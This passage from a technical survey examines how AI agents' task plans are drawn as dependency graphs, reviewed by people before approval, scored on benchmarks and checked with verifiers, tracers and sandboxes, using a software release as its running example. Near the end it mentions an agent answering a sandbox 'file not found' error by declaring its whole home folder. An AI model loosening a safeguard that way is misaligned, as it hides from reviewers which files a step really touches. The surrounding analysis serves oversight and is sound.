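| With one box for test, scan and build | 5 | 4 | fetch, check and build, approve, publish, notify |

The short version is a straight line, so it is easy to see that approval comes before publication. But it hides the overlap between build and scan, which is the feature a careful reviewer might object to. If the step in the middle box fails, the drawing also doesn't show whether a package already exists.

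Grouping the wrong steps can create a loop. Suppose somebody puts build and publish into one box called "package" because both handle the package. Approve has to wait for the box because build is inside it, and the box has to wait for approve because publish is inside it. The full graph has no loop, but the shortened one cannot run if the software treats the box as a single step.

Dumas (2016) reports little agreement on how to divide up process models and little evidence comparing the methods. Researchers have divided models by size, by data, by the people responsible, or by criteria borrowed from software design. For someone approving an agent's work, grouping steps by what they can change probably makes more sense. Steps that only read code and write to a temporary folder can share a box with little risk. A step that publishes, pays, deletes or asks for approval should stay visible. Otherwise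 an agent could get approval for a box called "prepare release" that also uploads the package.

### How well people review agents' plans

People who review plans have to judge the work as well as read the drawing. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested this in *Plan-Then-Execute* with 248 online participants, who used an assistant built on GPT-3.5 Turbo for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights. The assistant wrote a plan as numbered text, with up to three levels of detail, and then turned each main step into an action in a simulated environment.

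The researchers chose three tasks with correct plans and three with faulty ones. The faulty plan for the currency task put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction. Depending on their assigned group, participants could edit the plan, check and correct each action during the run, do both, or do neither.

All participants said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. The table combines the two groups that could not edit the plans, 127 people in all. The percentages in the third column are calculated from the group averages that He and colleagues report. The last column covers only the group that could not intervene at all.

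| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan (%) | Correct result without intervention (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Currency exchange | faulty | 84 | 0 |
| Credit card payment | faulty | 84 | 78 |
| TV repair booking | faulty | 94 | 44 |
| Alarm | correct | 95 | 95 |
| Flight booking | correct | 86 | 98 |
| Trip to Japan | correct | 81 | 6 |

Across the three tasks of each kind, people trusted both the faulty and the correct plans about 87 percent of the time, so their trust was almost no guide to whether a plan was right. The credit card plan is weaker evidence of misplaced trust. The experts marked it down for a mismatched action, but it still worked in 78 percent of cases, so people who expected it to succeed were usually right. The currency plan is the clearest case of misplaced trust, because it never worked and only about one person in six distrusted it.

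Letting people edit the plans did not help much. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, though one participant said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." In the currency task, where the plan needed one step split into two, the share of correct results rose from zero to 10 percent in one group and 13 percent in the other. In the alarm task, where the plan was already correct, editing made the results worse. The two groups that could not edit got 95 and 89 percent of the alarms right, and the two that could got 75 and 82 percent.

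People deleted steps 394 times, more often than they added and split steps combined. Deletion is risky in a graph because the plan can lose a prerequisite and still pass every structural check. If a reviewer of the release deletes scan because it looks like a duplicate of test, for example, approve waits for two steps instead of three and the checks still pass. An editor could reduce this risk by showing which steps would lose a prerequisite before it accepts the deletion.

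Checking actions during the run worked better in one task, planning a trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the assistant often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. People who could check each action got a correct trip in 22 to 23 percent of cases, compared with 3 to 6 percent for the others. He et al. conclude that involvement during execution brings more consistent benefits than involvement in planning, although it made no significant difference in most tasks. It also required more effort from participants, and they felt less confident.

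For the release, this supports keeping the approve step in the graph even if somebody has already approved the graph. At minute 12 the approver can open the package and test report, which do not exist yet when the reviewer reads the plan. In the study, 235 of the 717 tasks with a top-rated plan still ended with a wrong result, nearly always because the model filled in a wrong value or failed to produce a valid action. A graph of concrete tool calls avoids some of this, since the reviewer can see the calls and many of their arguments. He and colleagues similarly suggest showing the predicted action next to each step of the plan.

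The participants were members of the public with simulated money at stake and a bonus of £0.05 for each good plan and each correct result, whereas an engineer who reviews a real release has to deal with the complaints if the package is faulty. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also an old model. A newer one would probably write fewer faulty plans, but its remaining mistakes might look just as convincing, and a reviewer who rarely sees a mistake may check less carefully.

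The study used numbered text, so it did not test whether a drawing would help people catch more faults. A graph would probably have helped with the currency plan if each node had to be exactly one tool call, because the reader would have seen one transaction where the request mentioned two. It would have helped less with the credit card plan, where the number of steps could look right even though one was the wrong action.

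A reviewer can answer a general question such as "do you trust this plan?" without reading the plan closely. Before accepting an approval, the software could ask which steps must finish before publish can start, and whether build can run while scan is still running. It can check the answers against the graph. With the faulty line `publish($4)`, a reviewer who answered that publish waits for approve would learn before the run that it waits only for fetch and build.

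## Checking that the declared dependencies are right

A reviewer who fully understands a graph can still approve a wrong one, because edges may be missing or false. A missing edge lets a step start too early. If the graph lacks the edge from test to approve, the approver can decide before the tests have finished, and a failed test no longer blocks anything. A false edge makes a step wait for no reason. An edge from build to test, for example, would delay the tests until minute 6 and lengthen the release from 20 minutes to 24. A broken build would also prevent the tests from running.

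Missing edges are usually worse. Four extra minutes cost little, while an untested package may reach thousands of people before anyone notices.

### Scoring a graph against a reference

Researchers usually measure a planner by comparing its edges with those of a reference graph that they take to be correct. If $E$ is the set of edges the planner drew and $E^*$ the set in the reference, then

$$P = \frac{|E \cap E^*|}{|E|}, \qquad R = \frac{|E \cap E^*|}{|E^*|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

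Precision, $P$, is the share of drawn edges that are correct, so false edges lower it. Recall, $R$, is the share of correct edges that the planner drew, so missing edges lower it. F1 combines the two into one number. Graph edit distance is the smallest number of changes, such as adding or deleting a step or an edge, that turns one graph into the other. Exact match is the strictest measure, because a graph with any mistake counts as wrong.

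The table applies these measures to the release graph and four faulty versions of it.

| Graph | Precision | Recall | F1 | Edit distance | End of the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct graph | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | minute 20 |
| Extra edge from build to publish | 0.89 | 1 | 0.94 | 1 | minute 20 |
| Extra edge from build to test | 0.89 | 1 | 0.94 | 1 | minute 24 |
| No edge from test to approve | 1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 1 | minute 16 |
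| No edge from test to approve, extra edge from build to scan | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 2 | minute 20 |

The scores barely differ between harmless and dangerous mistakes. The redundant edge from build to publish doesn't affect the run, but it lowers F1 exactly as much as the edge that adds four minutes. Dropping the edge from test to approve is dangerous, but it lowers F1 by about the same amount and even looks like an improvement because the run ends earlier, at minute 16.

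The graph with two mistakes is the hardest to catch by watching it run. Scan now waits for build and ends at minute 12, so approve starts at minute 12, as in the correct plan. The tests normally end at minute 12 too, and the release takes its usual 20 minutes. But the later steps don't wait for the tests. If the tests last more than 10 minutes, approve starts without their result. If they last more than 15, publish starts at minute 17 while they are still running. The missing dependency could stay hidden for months, until the tests are slow or fail.

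Comparing ordered pairs of steps instead of edges solves part of the problem. The correct graph and the graph with the redundant edge order the same 18 pairs, so both score 1. The graph with two mistakes orders 16 pairs, 15 of them correctly, which gives a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.83. Recall falls further than it does for edges because removing one edge leaves test unordered relative to approve, publish and notify. The score also gives every pair the same weight, although a reviewer cares far more about the order of test and publish than about the order of scan and build. A list of the missing pairs is more useful than these scores.

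High accuracy per edge can also leave many graphs with at least one mistake. If a planner gets each edge right 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that all eight edges of the release are right is

$$0.95^8 \approx 0.66$$

For a plan with 37 edges, which is about 32 steps at the same ratio, the chance that every edge is correct drops to 15 percent. A planner would need 99.4 percent accuracy per edge to get the whole release right 95 percent of the time. Real errors probably cluster, since a model that misunderstands one tool may get several of its edges wrong, and this would leave more graphs entirely correct than calculated. The calculation also leaves out false edges, which would leave fewer entirely correct.

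### How often models get the edges right

In *PeakBench*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 300 executable workflows. They started with about 1,200 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to language models. For each workflow, they sampled some of these tools and had a language model write a user request that needs them. The 150 easy workflows have two to four tool calls, the 100 medium ones have five to eight, and the 50 hard ones have 10 to 15.

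To find the true dependencies, the researchers ran each workflow in a sandbox and recorded which calls used the output of earlier ones. Then they changed the order of the calls and watched for failures such as missing inputs. In the release example, running test before fetch would have failed, showing that test depends on fetch, while scan and build would have worked in either order.

Each model received the request and the tool descriptions and had to work out which calls must wait for which.

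| Model | Edge F1 | Average edit distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.839 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.807 | 0.54 |
| GLM-5 | 0.772 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.771 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.764 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.733 | 0.81 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.688 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.663 | 1.14 |

GPT-5 averaged 0.42 edits per graph, and a wrong graph needs at least one, so at least 58 percent of its graphs were exactly right. That is a decent result, but half of the workflows have four calls or fewer. Chen and colleagues report only averages over all 300 workflows, not scores for each difficulty level. The release has seven steps and would belong to the medium group, where GPT-5 probably does worse than its overall average.

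Connecting tools seems to be harder than choosing them. TaskBench, an older benchmark, also gives each request a reference graph. Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o on it in *GNNVerifier*. On everyday tasks, such as shopping and web searches, the model scored 97 percent F1 on the choice of tools and 84 percent on the edges, and 73 percent of its graphs matched the reference exactly. On pipelines of AI models, the figures were 80, 55 and 34 percent. Some of the gap between the tool and edge scores arises because an edge can only be right if the tools at both ends are.

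The best exact-match rate on *OrchDAG*, a benchmark from October 2025, was 24 percent, from GPT-4o with three worked examples in its prompt. Claude 4 and Claude 3.7 reached 23 percent at best, DeepSeek-R1 reached 14, Claude 3.5 reached 9, and two small Qwen2.5 models reached at most 3. The requests are deliberately difficult. The prompt includes irrelevant tools, and one tool often returns a value under a different name from the one the next tool expects. *OrchDAG*'s edit distance also treats a step as correct only if the tool, the parameter names and all the values agree. If its exact-match rate uses the same rule, some of the failures come from wrong arguments rather than wrong edges.

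They also trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. One version learned to call tools step by step, without writing a graph. It got 61 percent of the individual steps right but not a single complete request. Another version learned to write the graph first, with a reward for coming close to the reference:

$$R_{\text{DAG}} = 1 - \frac{\text{GED}(g_1, g_2)}{\text{GED}(g_1, \emptyset) + \text{GED}(g_2, \emptyset)}$$

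Here $g_1$ is the model's graph, $g_2$ the reference, GED the edit distance and $\emptyset$ an empty graph. If every change counts as 1, building the release graph from nothing takes 15 changes (seven steps and eight edges), so the version with two mistakes would earn 1 − 2/30 = 0.93. With this reward, the model got up to 40 percent of the graphs exactly right. When only perfect graphs were rewarded, it still got none right after 15 training steps, probably because it almost never produced a perfect graph to learn from. Accuracy was lower, between 16 and 35 percent, when the model had to plan a second request in the same conversation.

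All these models have successors, so the scores probably understate what a current model can do. GPT-5, the best planner in PeakBench, is older than the GPT-5.5 that another benchmark in this section uses. The scores still suggest that reviewers should expect some plans, especially long ones, to have a wrong edge.

### Is the reference graph right?

The scores depend on the reference graphs being correct. Chen and colleagues asked people to check about 100 of these graphs against the request, the tool descriptions and the record of the run, and about 94 percent matched the structure that the checkers considered best. At that rate, around 18 of the 300 references would be wrong. This hardly affects the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, but it makes the difference between GLM-5 and o3 meaningless.

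Their method would also miss the release's dependency on approval. They define a dependency as a need for another step's output or side effect, but the sandbox checks for failures in the flow of data, and publishing before approval causes no such failure. A reference graph built that way would omit the approval edge, and a planner that correctly drew it would lose points for a false edge. *OrchDAG* omits approvals too, because it includes an edge only where one tool's output feeds another tool's input. A good score on either benchmark is therefore little evidence that a planner will make publishing wait for approval.

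*OrchDAG* also creates each graph before the request it is meant to fulfil. The software picks the graph's shape, a language model invents tools to fill it, and the model then writes a matching request. Automatic rules check that every reference points to an output that exists, but they cannot check that somebody reading the request would need exactly that graph.

Many requests have more than one good solution. *MCPToolBench++* (Fan, Ding et al., 2025) reports that on route-planning tasks, some models passed the two addresses straight to the route planner, while others first converted both to coordinates. If the reference contains the three-step version, a model that solves the task in one call has neither of the two expected edges and gets an edge recall of zero, although its plan works.

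Fan and colleagues propose a looser measure for graphs, which checks only whether the last calls match those in the reference. It would be too loose for the release, because a plan that ends with the right notification would pass even without an approval. They give no results for this measure, but they do report how often five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the right tool with the right arguments, and how often the call then succeeded. These two rates can differ widely. On web-browsing tasks, Qwen3-coder picked the right tool and arguments for 89 percent of calls, but only 29 percent succeeded when run.

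WorFBench, from 2025, also compares generated workflows with reference sequences or graphs, according to *OrchBench*. *OrchBench* instead includes the graph in the question, so models do not have to predict it. Language models wrote these graphs as well. Of 70 sampled graphs, 24 were rejected by at least one of the language models acting as judges, mostly for repeated work, unnatural splits or branches that never reach the final answer. These flaws would be a serious problem in a test of dependency prediction, but they matter less here because the models only have to respect the edges they receive.

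### When the graph is right and the run still goes wrong

In the other half of PeakBench, models received the correct graph and had to choose a start time for every call on a simulated machine with limited resources. The measure of overload adds up how far the running calls exceed the machine's limits, and for how long:

$$\text{CVA} = \sum_k \Delta_k \sum_m \max\left(0,\; \frac{L_{k,m}}{C_m} - 1\right)$$

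CVA stands for capacity violation area. $\Delta_k$ is the length of period $k$, $L_{k,m}$ is the load on resource $m$ in that period, and $C_m$ is the machine's capacity for that resource. Suppose test and build each need 3 gigabytes of memory and the machine has 4. They overlap from minute 2 to minute 6 and together need 1.5 times the available memory, so the overload is 4 × 0.5 = 2 minutes, and the machine may crash even though the release graph is correct.

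The table shows some of the results, averaged over small, medium and large machines. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the last two columns are calculated from the changes that Chen and colleagues report.

| Who sets the start times | Seconds | Overload | Seconds, knowing each call's needs | Overload, knowing each call's needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software that starts every ready call at once | 8.62 | 5.87 | – | – |
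| Software that runs one call at a time | 15.19 | 2.93 | – | – |
| Best simple scheduling rule | – | – | 9.13 | 2.93 |
| GPT-5 | 13.28 | 3.70 | 8.97 | 3.16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.63 | 4.03 | 9.11 | 2.94 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.62 | 3.46 | 9.13 | 3.49 |

Running one call at a time avoids all overlap, so the remaining overload of 2.93 must come from single calls that are too big for the machine. Without information about memory and processor use, the models mostly guessed which calls to delay. They were slower than software that starts everything at once and still caused avoidable overload. GPT-5 was the best at finding dependencies, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which ranked sixth, caused less overload. With the information, most models became faster and safer, and the best roughly equalled a simple scheduling rule. These results favor letting ordinary software handle the scheduling in a release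 and giving it the memory limits.

Dividing the work among several agents creates another way to lose a dependency. In *OrchBench*, a model receives the graph, assigns its tasks to agents, and must declare every result that one agent has to pass to another. A simulator counts the hand-offs that the model left out.

| Model | Forgotten hand-offs, 20 tasks | Forgotten hand-offs, 100 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
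| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.16 | 4.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.58 | 5.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 6.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.79 | 7.58 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.97 | 13.00 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.60 | 14.37 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Mini | 3.47 | 22.70 |

With 1,000 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 left out an average of 872 hand-offs per plan, and Gemini 3.1 Pro left out none. The models write general rules for hand-offs, such as "pass everything from the analysis stage to the synthesis stage", which software then expands. Gemini may have left out none because its rules were broad enough to cover every case.

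A planner does not need to be good at remembering hand-offs, because software can add them. When the researchers had software add all the forgotten hand-offs, the gap in simulated quality between Gemini and Doubao fell from 0.247 to 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the software can only add hand-offs for edges in the graph. The eight-edge release graph omits the redundant edge from build to publish, so if one agent builds the package and another publishes it, the software won't add the hand-off between them. A team that divides the work among agents should therefore keep redundant data dependencies in the graph, even if the drawing hides them.

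### Automatic verifiers

No reference graph exists for a new request, so a reviewer needs some other way to find suspicious edges. Hao and colleagues built a verifier from a graph neural network, a model that passes information along edges so that its output for each step depends on the neighbouring steps too. To train it, they damaged correct plans by swapping a tool for a similar one, deleting steps from the middle of a chain, or merging several steps into one. The verifier learned to give a whole plan a plausibility score and to mark the risky steps and edges. If the score is too low, a language model can replace a marked tool or insert a step on a marked edge. The software keeps the revision only if the verifier's score goes up.

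The table shows GPT-4o's results, as percentages, when it wrote each plan in one go. The first three datasets come from TaskBench, and the fourth, UltraTool, has more tools.

| Dataset | Edge F1, first plan | Edge F1, with verifier | Exact match, first plan | Exact match, after self-review | Exact match, with verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HuggingFace (AI pipelines) | 55.3 | 60.7 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 43.8 |
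| Multimedia | 64.4 | 70.7 | 49.6 | 48.4 | 58.6 |
| DailyLife | 84.2 | 87.5 | 72.8 | 48.2 | 78.8 |
| UltraTool | 46.4 | 52.8 | 36.8 | 30.8 | 42.8 |

The self-review column shows results after the language model was asked to improve its own plan without outside feedback. Hao and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o on 12 combinations of dataset and planning method, and exact matches became rarer in all of them. On DailyLife the choice of tools barely changed, but edge F1 fell from 84 to 60 percent, so the model mostly broke connections that had been right. Asking an agent to "double-check the dependencies" may well make the graph worse.

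The verifier helped on every dataset, though more than half of the graphs for AI pipelines and for UltraTool were still wrong. A much simpler method did nearly as well on UltraTool, with 42.4 percent exact matches. It checks each edge against a list of which tools can connect and asks the language model to fix any edge between tools that cannot.

For the release, the verifier's main limitation is that it judges only the edges in the plan. If the edge from test to approve is missing, the remaining edges all look normal. The score for the whole graph might drop, but the only permitted repairs are replacing a tool and inserting a step, so the verifier can't connect two existing steps. The training examples never contained that mistake either. The verifier may even give a correct approval edge a low score, because it checks partly whether the second tool accepts the first tool's output type,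 and the publishing command does not take an approval as input. A team could still use it to catch a wrong tool or a skipped step, the errors it was trained on.

### Asking about the pairs with no path

A person can look for missing edges without any reference by taking each pair of steps that no path connects and checking whether both orders would be acceptable. If not, an edge is missing.

In the correct release graph, only the three pairs among test, scan and build need an answer. The graph with two mistakes has five such pairs.

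| Pair with no path | Is either order acceptable? |
| --- | --- |
| test and scan | Yes |
| test and build | Yes, if they do not interfere with each other's files |
| test and approve | No, the approver needs the test report |
| test and publish | No, nobody should publish an untested package |
| test and notify | No, the announcement would come before the test result |

One edge from test to approve resolves the last three. Answering "may we publish before the tests finish?" takes a few seconds and reveals a mistake that doesn't show up in an F1 of 0.875 or an ordinary 20-minute run.

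This method cannot find false edges, because a false edge orders its two steps and so removes the pair from the list. The faulty graph has an edge from build to scan, so the reviewer is never asked about that pair, even though a cautious reviewer would want the scan to come first. To find false edges, the reviewer has to check what the later step of each edge needs from the earlier one. Scan needs the source code from fetch and nothing from build, so the edge from build to scan should be removed. If there are too many edges to check, those on the critical path are worth checking first, since a false edge elsewhere may not delay anything.

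The list of pairs can get long when many steps run in parallel, and most of the questions will be dull. A program can shorten the list by keeping only the pairs that include a step with lasting effects, such as publishing, paying, deleting or sending a message. In the correct release graph, publish and notify are ordered relative to every other step, so the shortened list is empty. In the faulty graph, the list contains the pairs test and publish, and test and notify, which are enough to find the mistake.

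For work that a team repeats, an even better option is to check one release graph carefully, keep it, and have a program compare every new plan with it. Unlike a benchmark score, the comparison can show what changed, for example that "approve" no longer waits for "test". Checking a graph need not take long. Auditors for Chen and colleagues spent four to five minutes on each, although they also had a record of the run, which a reviewer does not have before approving a plan.

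The question about test and build is the hardest in the table. Answering it requires knowing which files the two steps read and write, and an ordinary task graph does not list them.

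## Finding dependencies the graph does not declare

Suppose the test step starts by changing the server address in a settings file, so that the tests use a practice server instead of the real one. The build step copies the same file into the package. No edge joins the two steps, so both start at minute 2. If build copies the file before test changes it, the package contains the real address. Otherwise, everyone who installs the new version will connect to the practice server.

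The tests pass, the scan finds nothing, and the approver gets a package that installs normally. But the two steps have an undeclared dependency, which is a real dependency that the graph does not show. The planner had no way of knowing about it, because descriptions like "run the tests" and "build the package" don't mention a settings file.

The number of workers can change the result. Test has a lower number than build in the plan, so an executor with one worker that takes calls in numerical order always runs test first and makes the wrong package. With three workers, the two steps start together and the package can differ from one run to the next.

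The fault is even harder to find if the `test` task restores the file when it finishes. All six serial orders then produce the right package, and the package is wrong only when tasks overlap. Chen and colleagues looked for dependencies by reordering calls and watching for failures. Their method would probably miss both versions of this problem because no call fails.

### When two steps may overlap

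In 1966 the computer scientist Arthur Bernstein gave conditions under which two pieces of a program can run in either order, or at the same time, without changing the result. Let $R(a)$ be everything that step $a$ reads and $W(a)$ everything that it writes. Steps $a$ and $b$ may safely overlap if

$$W(a) \cap R(b) = \emptyset, \qquad R(a) \cap W(b) = \emptyset, \qquad W(a) \cap W(b) = \emptyset$$

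Neither step may write something the other reads, and they may not both write the same thing. They may both read the same thing.

| Step | Reads | Writes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| test | source code, settings file | settings file, test report |
| scan | source code, settings file | scan report |
| build | source code, settings file | package |

Scan and build meet the conditions, but test and build do not, because test writes the settings file that build reads. Test and scan also break them, but this is probably harmless because a different server address is unlikely to affect a search for security flaws. Tasks that meet the conditions can safely overlap, but some that break them can too.

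*A Model for Detecting Faults in Build Specifications* (Sotiropoulos, Chaliasos and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in a Java project that the third condition covers. One task packed the program together with the libraries it needs, and another packed only the program. Both saved their packages under the same file name, so the project kept only the package saved last.

Bernstein's conditions show that test and build conflict, but not which should go first. An edge in either direction lengthens the release to 24 minutes. The edge from build to test gives the right package, but the reverse gives the wrong one every time. Letting test work on its own copy of the source folder instead keeps the release at 20 minutes.

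Filling in the table is the hard part, because a test script may start a dozen other programs and its author rarely knows every file they touch. Developers have the same problem when they write build scripts, and researchers have measured how often the developers get it wrong.

### What a missing line in a Makefile does

A Makefile is a list of rules. Each rule names a file to produce, the files it depends on, and the commands that produce it:

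```
program: main.o
	cc main.o -o program
main.o: main.c
	cc -c main.c
```

Suppose `main.c` also uses a header, a file of shared definitions, called `version.h`, but the rule for `main.o` omits it. A full build still works, because Make runs every command and the compiler finds the header by itself. If a programmer then changes only `version.h` and runs Make again, Make does an incremental build, which reruns only the rules whose listed files have changed. Because `main.c` has not changed, Make keeps the old `main.o` and reports success, and the program still has the old version number.

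Undeclared dependencies cause a different failure in parallel builds. If another rule generates `version.h` during the build, Make may compile `main.c` before the header exists, because no declared dependency makes it wait. *Detecting Incorrect Build Rules* (Licker and Rice, 2019) explains that with a single worker the jobs usually happen to run in the right order, so the mistake stays hidden until somebody turns on parallelism. *An empirical study of unspecified dependencies in make-based build systems* (Bezemer, McIntosh and colleagues, 2017) describes a case from the Linux kernel in which one system image depended on another but the build script did not declare this, so the dependent image was invalid at random times in parallel builds.

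A failure that is rare with a few parallel jobs can happen every time with more. *Escaping Dependency Hell* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports two build steps in the libco library that raced for the same file. Of 100 builds with four parallel jobs, four failed. With more than five jobs, all 100 failed. A trial run on a small machine may therefore show little about how the same graph behaves on a large one.

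A race between tasks can affect what a project publishes. In caffeine, a popular Java project, one task generated source files and another packed the sources for upload to a public repository. The build declared no dependency between them, so the project could upload an empty package. The developers confirmed and fixed the fault after Sotiropoulos and colleagues reported it.

The parallel kind of mistake can affect an agent's run whenever steps overlap, and the incremental kind matters when the agent reuses earlier results. For instance, it might change a source file after a failed test, rerun the test and build steps, and keep the old scan report.

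### Comparing declared and actual file access

A program must open files through the operating system, so a tracing tool can record every file it opens. Researchers run a build under a tracer, list the files that each task read and wrote, and compare them with the declared dependencies.

Bezemer and colleagues did this for four large projects and then worked out by hand why each kind of dependency was missing. Licker and Rice's tool, mkcheck, traces one full build, instead of reading the Makefiles, to learn which files depend on which. It then changes the source files one at a time, runs an incremental build after each change, and checks whether the build tool recreated the right files. This method, which they call build fuzzing, works with several build tools but can be very slow. On the image-processing library OpenCV, mkcheck took almost 54 hours. Fan and colleagues' tool, VeriBuild, took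 about an hour because it reads the declared dependencies from the build scripts.

BuildFS, by Sotiropoulos and colleagues, also needs only one full build. It marks where each task begins and ends, records what the task declares, and looks for files that two tasks touch. If the declared graph does not order those tasks, BuildFS reports a fault, even if the build succeeded. *Detecting Build Dependency Errors in Incremental Builds* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes EChecker, which starts from one full build and then updates its list of actual dependencies from each change to the code.

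| Tool or study | Projects | What it found | What the checks showed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bezemer and colleagues | 4 | 1.23 million undeclared dependencies | 36 were bugs |
| mkcheck | selected from about 500 | Faulty rules in 30 projects | False alarms in a few projects, including Linux |
| BuildFS | 612 | Faults in 324 projects | Developers of 47 projects fixed 237 faults |
| VeriBuild | 42 | 2,488 missing or unnecessary dependencies | 271 reports were false alarms |
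| EChecker | 12, over 240 code changes | 1,635 missing and 663 unnecessary dependencies | 32 false alarms |

Most undeclared dependencies are harmless. In the study by Bezemer and colleagues, two thirds involved temporary files or files the build system makes for its own use. Another 394,552 existed because the Linux developers deliberately leave out a few files that almost everything uses, so that a small change doesn't rebuild nearly the whole kernel. All 36 bugs were in GLib, a collection of basic programming libraries. A GLib developer agreed that the proposed fixes were correct but said the problems did not occur in practice.

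A reviewer would probably stop reading such a raw list for an agent's plan. The list becomes useful when a program keeps only the files that one step writes and that another step, not ordered before or after the first, reads or writes.

Most of the faults behind the BuildFS total of 324 faulty projects affect only incremental builds. The tool found tasks with a missing order in 25 of the 312 projects that use Gradle, a build tool common in Java, and in 5 of the 300 that use Make. That rate, about 5 percent of all the projects, is a better guide than the total to how often a plan that runs once from the start might go wrong. But these were popular projects whose developers had had time to remove such mistakes, so the rate may well be higher for a graph that a model has just written.

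VeriBuild's false alarms matter for approvals. The tool calls a dependency unnecessary if the later task never opens a file that the earlier one provides. Of its 437 such reports, 155 were false alarms, and some of those were dependencies that developers had added only to set the order of tasks. The edge from approve to publish is this kind of dependency, so a tracer would list it as unnecessary, and somebody tidying the graph might delete it. Make has a notation for these "order-only" prerequisites, which VeriBuild could use to leave them off the list. An agent's graph should mark its ordering dependencies in a similar way.

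Checking has also become much faster. EChecker was 85 times faster than BuildFS on average, though the median speedup was only 16 times. *Efficient Build Dependency Verification Using eBPF and Incremental Analysis* (2026) presents mkcheck2, which traces builds with small programs that run inside the Linux kernel and avoids checking the whole graph again after every change. mkcheck2 cut the overhead of finding dependency errors by up to 99.7 percent. Across 300 Make projects, the average analysis of a code change took 24 seconds instead of 1,267, which is longer than the entire example release takes.

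Once a missing dependency is found, it still has to be declared. *Automatic Fixing of Missing Dependency Errors* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents MDfixer, which uses EChecker's reports to add the missing lines in the style of the existing Makefile. It uses a language model to help with implicit rules, which Make applies without anyone having written them out. MDfixer repaired all 6,161 missing dependencies that EChecker reported in 35 projects. The researchers sent 2,786 of the repairs to 17 projects, and the maintainers of 11 accepted 2,099. EChecker also judged the repairs, so the 100% repair rate does not account for anything EChecker overlooks.

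This kind of repair would be risky for the settings file. In a Makefile, the direction of a missing dependency is usually obvious, because the compiler needs the header, so the header must come first. In the release, the trace would show that test wrote the settings file and build read it. A program that followed the same logic would add an edge from test to build, and the release would then produce the wrong package every time. Somebody who knows which address belongs in the package has to choose the order.

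A tracer also records only what happens during the traced run. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe a script that reads a different input file when the computer's language is set to English. A trace on a computer set to German would not show the English file. BuildFS can also miss a dependency when one task has to read an existing file after another task has modified it, which is similar to the settings example. The researchers consider this uncommon because builds mostly create new files. Agents that write code often edit existing files, so a tracer for agents would have to record those edits.

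### Making undeclared access fail

The other remedy is to prevent a step from accessing anything not declared as its input. A build that depends only on its declared inputs is called hermetic. For each step, the software creates an empty folder called a sandbox, copies in the declared files, runs the step there, and copies out the declared results.

In the release, a sandbox gives test and build their own copies of the settings file, so they no longer conflict and nobody has to choose an order. A sandbox can also expose a missing edge. If build needed a file that test generates and the graph had no edge between them, build would fail with a "file not found" error on every run, regardless of the number of workers, and the author could add the edge.

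Some build tools already enforce declarations. Microsoft's CloudMake checks that each outside program opens only the files the developer listed, and detmake runs parallel Make builds so that a missing ordering constraint causes a failure every time. But Bezemer and colleagues report that Google's Bazel, according to its documentation, cannot catch every missing dependency.

The main drawback is the work of listing every dependency. Sotiropoulos and colleagues note that moving existing build scripts to a stricter tool can take a lot of engineering. An agent writes its plan from scratch, so the list adds little work. But an agent that meets a "file not found" error may respond by declaring its whole home folder. This removes the error, but the declaration no longer shows which files the task needs. Reviewers should therefore be suspicious of very broad declarations.

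Neither remedy covers everything a step can depend on.

| What the step depends on | Tracing | Sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An undeclared local file | Records the access | The step fails |
| A file that it reads only on some runs | Misses it unless a traced run reads it | The step fails on those runs |
| The current time | Often ignores it | Usually leaves the clock readable |
| A download that may change | Can record the connection, but not a later change to the file | The step fails if the sandbox blocks the network |
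| A record in a remote database | Can record the connection, but not what changed at the other end | The step fails if the sandbox blocks the network, even when it needs the record |

The clock caused some of mkcheck's false alarms. The Linux build regenerates one header every minute with the current time in it, and mkcheck could not determine why the files that use it kept changing. Licker and Rice also assume that a remote file never changes once a build has downloaded it.

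That assumption can fail in the release. If test and build each download the latest version of a library, and its author publishes a new version between the two downloads, the agent tests one version and ships the other. The two steps still satisfy Bernstein's conditions, because both only read the library and its author's update is not in the graph. The problem goes away if fetch downloads the library once and passes it to both steps.

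### Parallel calls in agents

Planners can draw an edge for a shared file only if their format allows it. Yue and colleagues' agent writes small graphs as it goes, in which one call depends on another if it needs "an output or state change" from the other. A change to a settings file is a state change, so this format allows an edge between test and build.

Knowing that the edge should be there is harder. To train the agent, Yue and colleagues built a map of dependencies between 50,011 tools. Three language models labelled pairs of tools as having a strong dependency, a conditional one or none, and a fourth broke ties. The map contains 43,087 strong and 104,416 conditional dependencies. Such a map could teach an agent that one tool needs another to log in first. It is unlikely to help with the release, because nothing about a tool called "run tests" suggests that this project's tests rewrite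 a settings file.

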